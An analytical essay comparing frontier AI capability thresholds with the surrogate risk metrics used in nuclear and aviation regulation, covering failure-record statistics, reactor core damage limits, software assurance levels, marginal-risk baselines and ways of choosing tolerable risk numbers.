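# Capability thresholds as surrogates for probabilistic risk limits in frontier AI

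## Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and the missing failure record

A capability threshold is an ability, chosen in advance, that requires an AI developer to add safeguards or stop once a model has it. The ability might be guiding someone without laboratory training through making a pathogen, or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, use these thresholds when deciding whether to train, release or hold back a model.

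Companies and their regulators want to limit harm, such as deaths, disabled infrastructure and economic loss, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how likely a particular model makes it. They therefore limit capability as a measurable surrogate, on the assumption that this will limit harm too. Aviation and nuclear regulators can state a tolerable probability outright because their industries have long records of what breaks and how often. AI has no such record for catastrophes, so whether a capability threshold is a defensible substitute for a risk limit depends on how people set the threshold without that record.

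### Risk, capability and compute

In safety engineering, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as defined in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of ten thousand deaths have the same average toll. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study of what AI companies could borrow from other industries, found that regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

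A risk threshold limits probability and severity together. For instance, a company might promise that releasing a model will add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to do X dollars of damage. A capability threshold ties safeguards to something the model can do, without specifying X or Y. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds by 2024. The terms are not used consistently, however. OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for lines that described model abilities and gave no likelihood or severity of harm.

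Compute thresholds track harm even less directly than capability thresholds do. They count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a number the developer knows early and is unlikely to get wrong. The EU AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in its "systemic risk" class, and a US executive order required reporting above 10^26 until the government revoked it in 2025. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can be more dangerous, but both relationships are loose. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

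The looseness of the second link matters most here. Touzet and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, and a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. Two models with identical scores on a biology test can pose very different risks if one company serves only vetted laboratories and the other lets anyone download the model. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, and the state of society's defences, and a test of the model measures none of these.

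### Two numerical limits, and how engineers check them

The best-known limit in aviation appears in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough. It defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of each such condition must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

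In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde estimated from accident counts that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept that number because aircraft certified under it and its accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

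Britain sets its nuclear limits on the risk to people rather than on the machine. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2026), a draft for consultation, sets two boundaries for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and inspectors should not press for further improvements. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The scheme goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose report called for published guidelines on tolerable risk. The Health and Safety Executive then wrote them (HSE, 1988).

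Engineers check the first of these limits by calculation rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. They break the catastrophe down into smaller failures and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that branches down from the disaster to the combinations of events that would cause it. The probabilities of two unlikely failures roughly add if either would be enough, and multiply if both must happen and neither makes the other more likely. The lowest branches end in single components, whose failure rates come, where possible, from the service history of the same or similar parts.

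One of the FAA's examples pairs a part that can break without anyone noticing with a part whose failure takes effect at once. The hidden part fails about four times in a million hours and can go unchecked for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken may reach 4 in 1,000. The other part fails once in ten million hours, or 2.5 times in ten million flights of two and a half hours. Multiplied together, these give a one-in-a-billion chance of losing both on the same flight. Neither part is anywhere near that reliable by itself, and failure rates of this size do show up in the records of a large fleet. (The FAA marks the pair as non-compliant all the same, because in such combinations it separately forbids hidden failures with a probability above 1 in 1,000.)

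Multiplying the two probabilities works only if the failures have no common cause, and much of the guidance deals with fires, leaks, shared power supplies and design errors that could disable both parts together. The FAA also generally rejects any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It accepts a calculated result within about a factor of three of the limit, since component data are seldom precise. It does not assign probabilities to flight crew errors because it does not consider it feasible to quantify them.

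For a complex nuclear plant, the equivalent exercise is called probabilistic safety analysis. It combines the reliability of the plant's safety systems with off-site conditions, including the weather and the position of a hypothetical neighbour. Many countries also use a measure of the plant itself, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core. EDF Energy compared the calculated risk to a member of the public from the UK version of the EPR reactor with the regulator's numerical targets.

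### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that an engineer has no data on the components and can only run the whole system and wait. Let each hour of operation carry the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the engineer can exclude, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

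(1 − p)^n = 0.05, that is, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 per hour takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, which is about three and a half years for one system or a few weeks for fifty copies running in parallel. Supporting a limit of one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 342,000 years for one system or 34 years for ten thousand copies running continuously.

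In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't feasibly show that software meets very strict reliability requirements. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a single failure with one system on test, and 114 years with ten thousand. They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

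AI's record is much shorter than any of these. Chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, and the four years since have passed without an AI catastrophe of the kind that capability thresholds target. Treating each year as a trial gives n = 4, which is too small for the 3/n shortcut. The exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53, so four years without such a catastrophe exclude only annual probabilities above about 53%. Counting days instead of years does not help, because the daily bound converts back to the same 53% a year. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

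This does not make 53% an estimate of the risk. There may be excellent reasons to believe the true risk is tiny, but they must rest on something other than the absence of a catastrophe so far.

Even the 53% bound is generous, because it assumes that the rate stayed constant while the models changed greatly. A varying rate is harder to estimate, as Butler and Finelli point out, because testers must estimate it separately for each point in time of interest. If only the past twelve months are relevant to today's models, n falls to 1 and the bound rises to 95%.

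### Why more testing time would not be enough

An aircraft safety assessment refers to one approved design, and the manufacturer must revisit it if the design is modified. Part of the trouble with AI is that developers release new models every few months, so each model is replaced before it has built up much of a record. How much of that record applies to its successor is doubtful. Ordinary software already had this problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and that a period of failure-free use in one setting usually cannot support a prediction for another, even a similar one. Engineers can learn less from earlier systems as the task becomes more novel.

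Unlike a worn valve, an attacker can adapt to a safety analysis. Attackers who learn which requests a company's safeguards block will try different ones. This undermines the arithmetic, which treats trials as independent draws from ordinary use. A safeguard that fails on one request in a billion looks very reliable under random testing, but once an attacker has found that request and shared it, the safeguard may fail every time someone uses it.

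The fault tree spared aviation a wait of three billion hours, but it is not available in the same form for AI either. It needs parts with known functions and separately measured failure rates. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers do not assemble a modern AI model from such parts; an optimisation procedure fits billions or trillions of numbers to data, and no blueprint of the result exists. Much of the path to a catastrophe also lies outside the model, in the intentions and skills of its users. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. They recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would help, but for now estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

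### Failures that can be sampled

Many AI failures are common enough to count, and for these a numerical limit makes more sense. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate modelled on aviation. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer then samples from that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, without needing to look inside the model.

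The running example is a car's automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The tester takes images the system classifies correctly and randomly alters each one to imitate glare, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor. For each altered image, the tester records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve's tail to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if such errors are too rare to appear in the sample. A second procedure averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

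On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, the bell-curve method came within 1% of the true probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the count took hours. The braking example is less convincing. Levy and Perl set its limit at one in a billion per operating hour, but present no measurements from a real braking system. The method also suits moderate limits far better than this one, which is borrowed from aviation, because the margin of error they use (Hoeffding's inequality) shrinks slowly as the sample grows. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 sampled images, and a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10^18, before converting images into operating hours.

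The method also has trouble with language models. When testers introduce random typing errors into text, the confidence scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds, although in one check the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. The certificate excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and a material update to the system voids it until testers repeat the sampling. This kind of sampling could show how often a chatbot's safeguards fail under ordinary variations in wording. That rate would help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe, but most of the dangers that capability thresholds address involve an attacker, a novel situation or both.

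For harms that nobody can sample, Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or, with more legitimacy, a regulator first set a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes the steps from a hazard to a harm and attaches a probability or size to each. They use the model to look for the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards, which becomes the capability threshold.

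## What a surrogate for a risk threshold must do: nuclear power and aviation software

Regulators in other industries already limit risk by limiting something easier to measure. In the United States, nuclear regulators have goals for the risk of death near a power plant, but they usually judge each plant by how often an accident would damage its reactor core. Aviation regulators limit how often a system failure may cause a crash, but they judge the software in that system by how carefully its developers wrote and checked it. Nuclear engineers can show in a few lines of arithmetic how limiting core damage limits the risk of death. Nobody can do a similar calculation for careful software development and the risk of a crash, but aviation regulators have relied on this substitute for decades.

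### From a risk of death to a reactor metric

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical safety goals. One covers prompt deaths, which follow within a year of a very high dose of radiation, and the other covers deaths from cancer. Each goal says that the risk from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk that people nearby already face from other causes. The NRC puts the ordinary yearly risk of death at about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and about 1 in 500 from cancer. The yearly limits are therefore 5 in 10 million for prompt death among people within a mile of the site and 2 in a million for cancer death among people within ten miles.

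To check a plant against these goals directly, analysts must estimate four things: how often accidents would damage the core, whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and what it would do to people living nearby. In a 2007 feasibility study known as NUREG-1860, the NRC explains that the work gets slower and the results less certain as analysts move from the plant to its surroundings. Repeating all four estimates for every decision that might change a plant's risk would be impractical.

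The NRC therefore uses two measures that need only the earlier steps. A core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year stands in for the cancer goal. A large early release frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year stands in for the prompt-death goal. "Early" means the material escapes before people nearby have effectively evacuated. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, notes that people sometimes call these figures "surrogate goals".

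To derive the release figure, the NRC starts from the full risk of prompt death to one person living near the plant:

risk of death = sum over all accidents of (frequency of the release × probability that such a release kills that person)

The NRC simplifies this by assuming that one accident dominates the sum and that it is the worst case. The containment opens early, nothing filters the release, and the neighbours are still at home. A detailed risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia gave a probability of death of about 0.03 in those circumstances. For a plant exactly at the release limit,

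0.00001 per year × 0.03 = 0.0000003 per year,

or 3 in 10 million, which is below the goal of 5 in 10 million.

The cancer calculation works the same way. The NRC assumes the containment is already open, so every damaged core leads to a large release. It takes the probability of cancer death given such a release, 0.004, from the Surry assessment. Multiplying this by a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year gives 4 in 10 million a year, a fifth of the goal.

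In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for a group that promotes advanced reactors, White (2024) does the same calculation in reverse and finds that the goals would permit a release frequency of 1.67 in 100,000 and a core damage frequency of 5 in 10,000. The NRC rounded both down to the nearest power of ten. White also points out that the accident behind the 0.03 contributes only 8% of Surry's calculated risk of prompt death. Another kind of release in the assessment has a higher probability, 0.034, and contributes 24% of the risk.

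These objections matter less than they seem to. Replacing 0.03 with 0.034 raises the answer to 3.4 in 10 million, which still meets the goal. The calculation also holds if no single accident dominates, because the combined risk cannot exceed the total release frequency multiplied by the highest probability of death. White's figures for Surry add up to about 1.6 in 100 million a year, roughly one-thirtieth of the goal.

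That ceiling holds only if analysts count every release that could kill people quickly. By White's labels, the release with the 0.034 probability isn't an early one, so a strict count of early releases could miss about a quarter of Surry's prompt-death risk. Another weakness is that both probabilities in NUREG-1860's derivation come from a single plant, Surry, although NUREG-1860 describes the two metrics as allowing for differences in weather, population and emergency planning between existing sites.

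The goals can also shift, because the NRC defined them as a share of other risks. White reports that the US rate of accidental death rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the 1986 policy would therefore let a reactor impose more risk on its neighbours. White doubts that overdoses belong in the total, since the policy refers to accidents to which the population is "generally exposed". The cancer death rate, by contrast, had fallen to about 1.4 in 1,000 by 2022. An updated cancer goal would be 1.4 in a million, which a plant at the core damage limit would still meet easily on the NRC's arithmetic.

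### How much weight the reactor metrics carry

The 1986 policy influenced later decisions even though it was not a regulation, as NRC staff noted when they proposed revising it. The NRC's commissioners responded by telling the staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The two reactor metrics have similarly informed decisions about plants without settling them.

More recently, staff drafting rules for new kinds of reactor tried to make the health goals binding and make applicants prove they met them. The commissioners rejected this. According to White, the proposed rule at the end of 2024 instead required each applicant to propose a risk metric or surrogate, justify it and show that the plant complied. White supports such a requirement but says no metric could establish adequate safety by itself. Regulators would still need other rules, including dose limits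 for workers and the public.

The NRC also requires several layers of protection, partly because a risk calculation may leave something out. NUREG-1860 would let designers vary the balance between stable operation, safety systems, physical barriers and emergency measures, but not remove any of them. A plant with a very low core damage frequency would still need some way to contain a release. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of fixed requirements and probability estimates in all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power, aviation, finance and submarine operations.

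### Why engineers cannot calculate their way around software testing

Testing alone cannot show that flight software meets aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could multiply failure rates, as they do for hardware. Under this approach, three teams would write the same program separately, and the three versions would vote on each answer.

In theory, this works very well if the versions fail independently. Suppose that each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. Two or more will then fail on the same run with a probability of about 3 × (1 in a million)², or three in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in a hundred million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

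Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so there is little reason to expect separately written programs to fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers found the same in later experiments.

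Testing could miss weaker dependence altogether. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence can justify a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but still not a strong enough claim for the most demanding systems.

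Testing is much faster, however, for software that acts rarely and that testers can run quickly. For a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time drops from over a million years to about 16 months. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them is no faster. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one useful case. When they can, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

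### What a software assurance level shows

Aviation regulators usually look for software to comply with the DO-178C guidelines, and they do not ask developers to prove a failure rate. Rapita Systems, a supplier to the industry, explains in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that this is because engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often design mistakes will cause a system to fail, although they can calculate how often broken components will.

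Safety engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function such as the autopilot stopped working, worked incorrectly or did something unintended. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts all three as failures. The severity of the worst outcome determines the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

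A higher level means more work for the developers. They review plans and designs, trace each requirement through to the code, and test the program against its requirements. At level A they must also show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. For some tasks, someone other than the author must check the work.

Level A approval therefore shows that the developers completed a long and demanding list of tasks. Those tasks probably remove many faults, but they do not measure how many remain or how often flight conditions will trigger them. Two programs could both meet every level A objective and fail at very different rates.

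Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* summarizes the five levels in a table that includes a column of maximum failure rates. These rates are targets for the failure conditions that the safety engineers identified, though a reader could easily mistake them for the measured reliability of the software. DO-178C has no method for converting completed tasks into a probability that a target is met.

Even the argument that DO-178C's tasks make software safe enough was largely unwritten. The standard's stated purpose is to produce software that works with a "level of confidence in safety" that satisfies airworthiness rules. In the Explicate '78 project, which the FAA helped to sponsor, NASA researchers had to reconstruct the reasoning that connects the guidelines to that purpose.

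Regulators have long known about the gap. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which was among the first airliners to depend on digital systems for safe flight. Yet Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software, according to *Design for Validation*.

The best argument for the practice is the safety record of the aircraft that regulators have certified this way. But that record is evidence for the whole certification system, including backup equipment, trained pilots and accident investigation, so it cannot show how much the assurance levels contributed or establish that a level A program meets the one-in-a-billion target.

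### Five tests for a surrogate

Neither industry has a published checklist for judging surrogates. The five tests in this table are a synthesis of the two cases, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Test | Reactor metrics | Software assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Stated link: is there an explicit path from the measure to the risk limit? | Yes, through the probability that a release kills someone nearby | No, only a general argument that careful work reduces faults |
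| Conservative conversion: do the assumptions err towards overstating the risk? | Mostly, though the probabilities come from one plant | No conversion exists |
| Stable link: does the same reading imply a similar risk in new designs and later years? | Reasonably, for existing types of reactor | Unknown |
| Easier measurement: is the surrogate easier to check than the risk itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to gaming: is it hard to improve the reading without reducing the risk? | Partly | Partly |

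A capability threshold that followed the nuclear example would need its own equivalent of the 0.03 figure, such as the yearly probability that a model with a certain ability leads to a certain harm. An advantage of an explicit number is that critics can correct it in a way they cannot correct an assurance level. For example, White showed that 0.03 was not the highest value at Surry, and anyone can work out whether that correction matters.

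How long such a number stays valid depends on what it was derived from. The NRC could derive its reactor metrics only because researchers had spent years studying severe accidents in light water reactors, the water-cooled type that US plants use. NUREG-1860 warns that the metrics may not suit other designs. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, for example, would release different amounts of radioactive material at different times, and analysts have few full risk assessments for deriving a new conversion. A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 could therefore correspond to a different risk of death at such a plant, and core damage might not be the right accident to measure.

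Both surrogates are easier to check than the risks they represent. To estimate a reactor's core damage frequency, analysts still need a long calculation about rare events, and they skip only the later steps needed to estimate the risk itself. For software, an auditor can check directly whether a team carried out the reviews and tests that its assurance level requires. Assurance levels are more convenient largely because they leave out the hardest question, how often the software will fail.

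Companies can game both surrogates because they produce much of the evidence about themselves. A plant operator could lower its calculated core damage frequency by assuming that its pumps are more reliable than they are. A software team could complete its reviews without looking hard for faults. Independent checks help in both industries. NUREG-1860 would also require operators to update their risk assessments with operating experience, so the calculated frequency would eventually reflect a pump's real failures.

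A company may also satisfy a surrogate honestly while the total risk grows. The NRC has traditionally assessed each reactor separately. If two reactors on one site were both exactly at the release limit, a neighbour's risk would be 6 in 10 million a year by the NRC's arithmetic, which exceeds the goal even though both reactors pass. NUREG-1860 proposed adding up the risk from all new reactors on a site, which matters for designs that replace one large reactor with several small ones.

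Deliberate attacks are harder to account for. The 1986 policy allowed analysts to leave sabotage out of the calculation, and NUREG-1860 states that the frequency of attacks is unknown. It proposes assuming that an attack has happened and estimating the harm that would follow, with only a qualitative scale for how often attacks occur. An operator can use that estimate to decide which defences to strengthen, but cannot tell whether the yearly risk of death from sabotage exceeds the goal without a numerical frequency.

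## Setting the tolerable level of harm: scope, baseline and probability

The NRC could work out how much core damage to allow because it had already decided how much risk of death a power plant may impose on its neighbours. There is no equivalent decision for frontier AI. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of an acceptable level as a political question that governments have so far mostly left to AI companies. Whoever sets the limit has to decide what it covers before choosing a number. "One in a million" could refer to one model or the whole industry, to one year or ten, and to all harm or only the harm that AI adds.

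### Which harms count

Koessler and colleagues suggest grouping risks by type of harm and, where it helps, by how the harm comes about, so that deaths from biological attacks and deaths from cyberattacks on infrastructure would have separate limits. Narrow groups let analysts use numbers where the data are good enough. They also match capability thresholds, which usually concern one field, such as biology. The drawback is that analysts can easily leave out harms without an obvious unit, such as disinformation, whereas deaths and economic damage are relatively easy to count.

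Several US states have already settled parts of this question through laws that define catastrophes in terms of deaths or dollars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants governments to go further and set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

The NRC could set its limit to protect people within a few miles of a power plant. AI companies serve customers worldwide, and a cyberattack can hit any connected system, so Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may need to cover harm anywhere.

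The time period is harder to choose. A limit on harm within a year of release would suit the way companies plan, but it would leave out later attacks. A group that started work on a biological weapon with a model's help might need several years to finish.

The scope of a limit also depends on how directly the model must cause the harm. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a given factor. For a general-purpose model, this test would cover a vast number of events to which the model contributed only slightly. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit could cover only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using the model. This would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude the hardship of a worker who loses a job to AI.

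The but-for test can also miss harm. If an attacker could have got the same help from either of two models, neither model counts as a cause of the attack under the test, because the attacker would have used the other if one had been unavailable.

### Sharing one limit among many scenarios

The FAA, which also licenses rocket launches, used to set a separate limit for each of the three main dangers to the public: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. Each limit was 30 expected casualties per million launches. As Koessler and colleagues recount, the agency simplified its licensing in 2016 by replacing the three limits with a single limit of 100 per million launches for all the dangers together. The permitted total hardly changed, since the three earlier limits added up to 90 per million.

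If the FAA had instead allowed 1 in 10,000 for each danger, a launch could have imposed three times as much risk and still passed. A limit therefore has to be stricter when it covers a narrower scenario. The aviation engineers applied the same logic when they gave each of a hundred failure conditions a hundredth of Concorde's target.

A single limit gives the operator more freedom. A rocket that carries no toxic fuel can use the whole allowance for debris, which is more than three times what the old rule permitted.

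Suppose a government tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that some AI model contributes to a catastrophe. Analysts identify ten ways this could happen, and five companies have models capable of all ten. Splitting the tolerated risk equally would allow each company a yearly chance of 1 in 500,000 for each scenario. If all five instead promised only to stay below 1 in 10,000 for each scenario, the total risk could be almost 50 times higher than intended, even though each company would appear to share the government's standard. Caputo and colleagues similarly observe that current discussion tends to focus on how individual companies manage their risks, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

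The total risk a limit allows also depends on its unit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online post that collects safety limits from many industries, lists a limit of 1 in 100 million per hour for random hardware failures in systems as critical as a car's brakes. That comes to 3 in a million a year for a car driven 300 hours a year, or 300 failures a year across 100 million such cars. If a limit were set for each AI model or each conversation, the total risk allowed would likewise grow with the number of models and users.

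### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Criminals attacked computer networks before they had AI, so a limit on the total risk of cyberattacks would make AI companies responsible for risk that exists without their models. For risks that predate AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and a chosen baseline. If a risk is entirely new, such as an AI system escaping human control, the baseline is zero and the marginal risk equals the total.

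They add that the increase should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be a disaster, while the same percentage rise in shark attack deaths would probably go unnoticed.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art, but AI developers have no shared reference point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The same release could look dangerous when compared with human performance but harmless when compared with a competitor's model.

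Comparing a model with its rivals makes some sense, because withholding a new model protects nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. It compares each release with existing tools and proprietary models, and treats one that only reproduces cheap and accessible abilities as adding very little risk. Releases that surpass the best proprietary models get the most intensive testing. However, the framework acknowledges that most evaluations don't systematically measure models against these baselines, and that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm may follow later.

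Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies. The change lowered the company's score for defining its risk tolerance.

Small increases in risk can add up if every developer measures from the current level. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack on a power grid starts at 1%, and every developer promises that a release will add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk at the time. The first release raises the total to 1.1%. The next developer counts that model as part of the baseline and raises the total from 1.1% to 1.2%. After 24 releases, four from each of six developers, the risk has more than tripled to 3.4%, although every developer has truthfully reported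 that each release added no more than 0.1 points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

The problem gets worse if the baseline includes models that rivals have not released yet. Suppose that any one model of a new generation would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, and that a second would add nothing because attackers need only one. Two developers who each expect the other to release its model can then both report an increase of zero, even though their releases together raise the risk by a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly in part because each expects its competitors to do so.

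A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a set date and capping the combined increase. With a cap of 0.5 points in the first example, the sixth release would fail. The total could no longer rise unnoticed, but the sixth developer would be penalised for the other five releases, so somebody would have to divide the allowance among developers. Analysts would also have to estimate how much risk there would be today if AI had not advanced since the baseline date, and that estimate becomes more speculative every year. Even so, a fixed baseline seems necessary for any limit meant to protect the public. Comparing a release with current rivals can help a company decide whether it adds to the risk, but cannot show whether the resulting level of risk is tolerable.

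### Three ways to choose a number

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose a tolerable level of harm by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considered everyday risks such as driving when it wrote its guidance on nuclear power. Everyday risks are an appealing baseline because people's behaviour shows what they will tolerate. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI. Car crashes also kill a few people at a time, so driving habits are little evidence of how society regards an event that could kill a million at once. Caputo and colleagues mention surveys of the people affected as another starting point.

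Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another. Many use the same limit for one person's yearly risk of death, 1 in a million, but they agree much less about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The looser figure comes from a British body's limits for transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Such accidents would cause an average of one death every 1,000 years at the British limit and one every 100 million years at the Swiss limit.

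Scope may explain part of this gap, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole country's traffic. It can't explain all such differences, because regulators also set different limits for the same technology, so anyone who copies a limit has to choose which regulator to follow. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, Japan and the United States set the limit for a large release from a reactor at 1 in 100,000 a year, while France and Russia set it at 1 in 10 million.

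Existing limits also give strange results when stretched to the size of the catastrophes that AI researchers worry about. Dutch nuclear regulators set the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at

1 in 100,000, divided by N².

For 10 deaths, N is 1 and the limit is 1 in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. The limit becomes 10,000 times stricter when deaths increase 100 times because the regulators wanted to be especially careful about large accidents. For a million deaths, the formula gives 1 in a quadrillion, while dividing by N instead of N² would give 1 in 10 billion. Nobody designed the rule for an event of this size, and no analysis of AI could show that a model met either limit.

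Cost-benefit analysis compares a risk with what society gets in return. Maritime regulators have used aviation as a benchmark, since it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's economic benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and required shipping to at least match it. With made-up numbers, if aviation earned $10 billion for each death, a shipping sector that earned $50 billion a year could cause up to five deaths a year.

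Repeating this calculation for AI would be easy, but the result would be hard to defend. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. An average of five deaths a year could also come from a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, which the Dutch formula would treat as far worse than five accidents that each kill one person. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty. They describe one alternative, which planners use for climate risks, that tests each option against many possible futures and favours options that do reasonably well in most of them. This method is largely untested for frontier AI.

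People who set a limit must allow for error, whichever method they use, because the limit could be so strict that it sacrifices benefits or so loose that it permits harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. This would favour strict limits on the risk of mass deaths even if the estimated benefits of AI are large.

Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that governments commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm when they set the acceptable level in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Companies must then show that their products meet that level, and usually cannot use the benefits to justify missing it. For example, a company that found its reactor too dangerous could not normally defend it by pointing out how useful the electricity would be.

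### Numbers proposed for AI

Russell has proposed one of the few numbers for tolerable risk. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in December 2025, he said that the human race would accept a risk of extinction from AI "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange. He reasoned that the risk should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar natural events.

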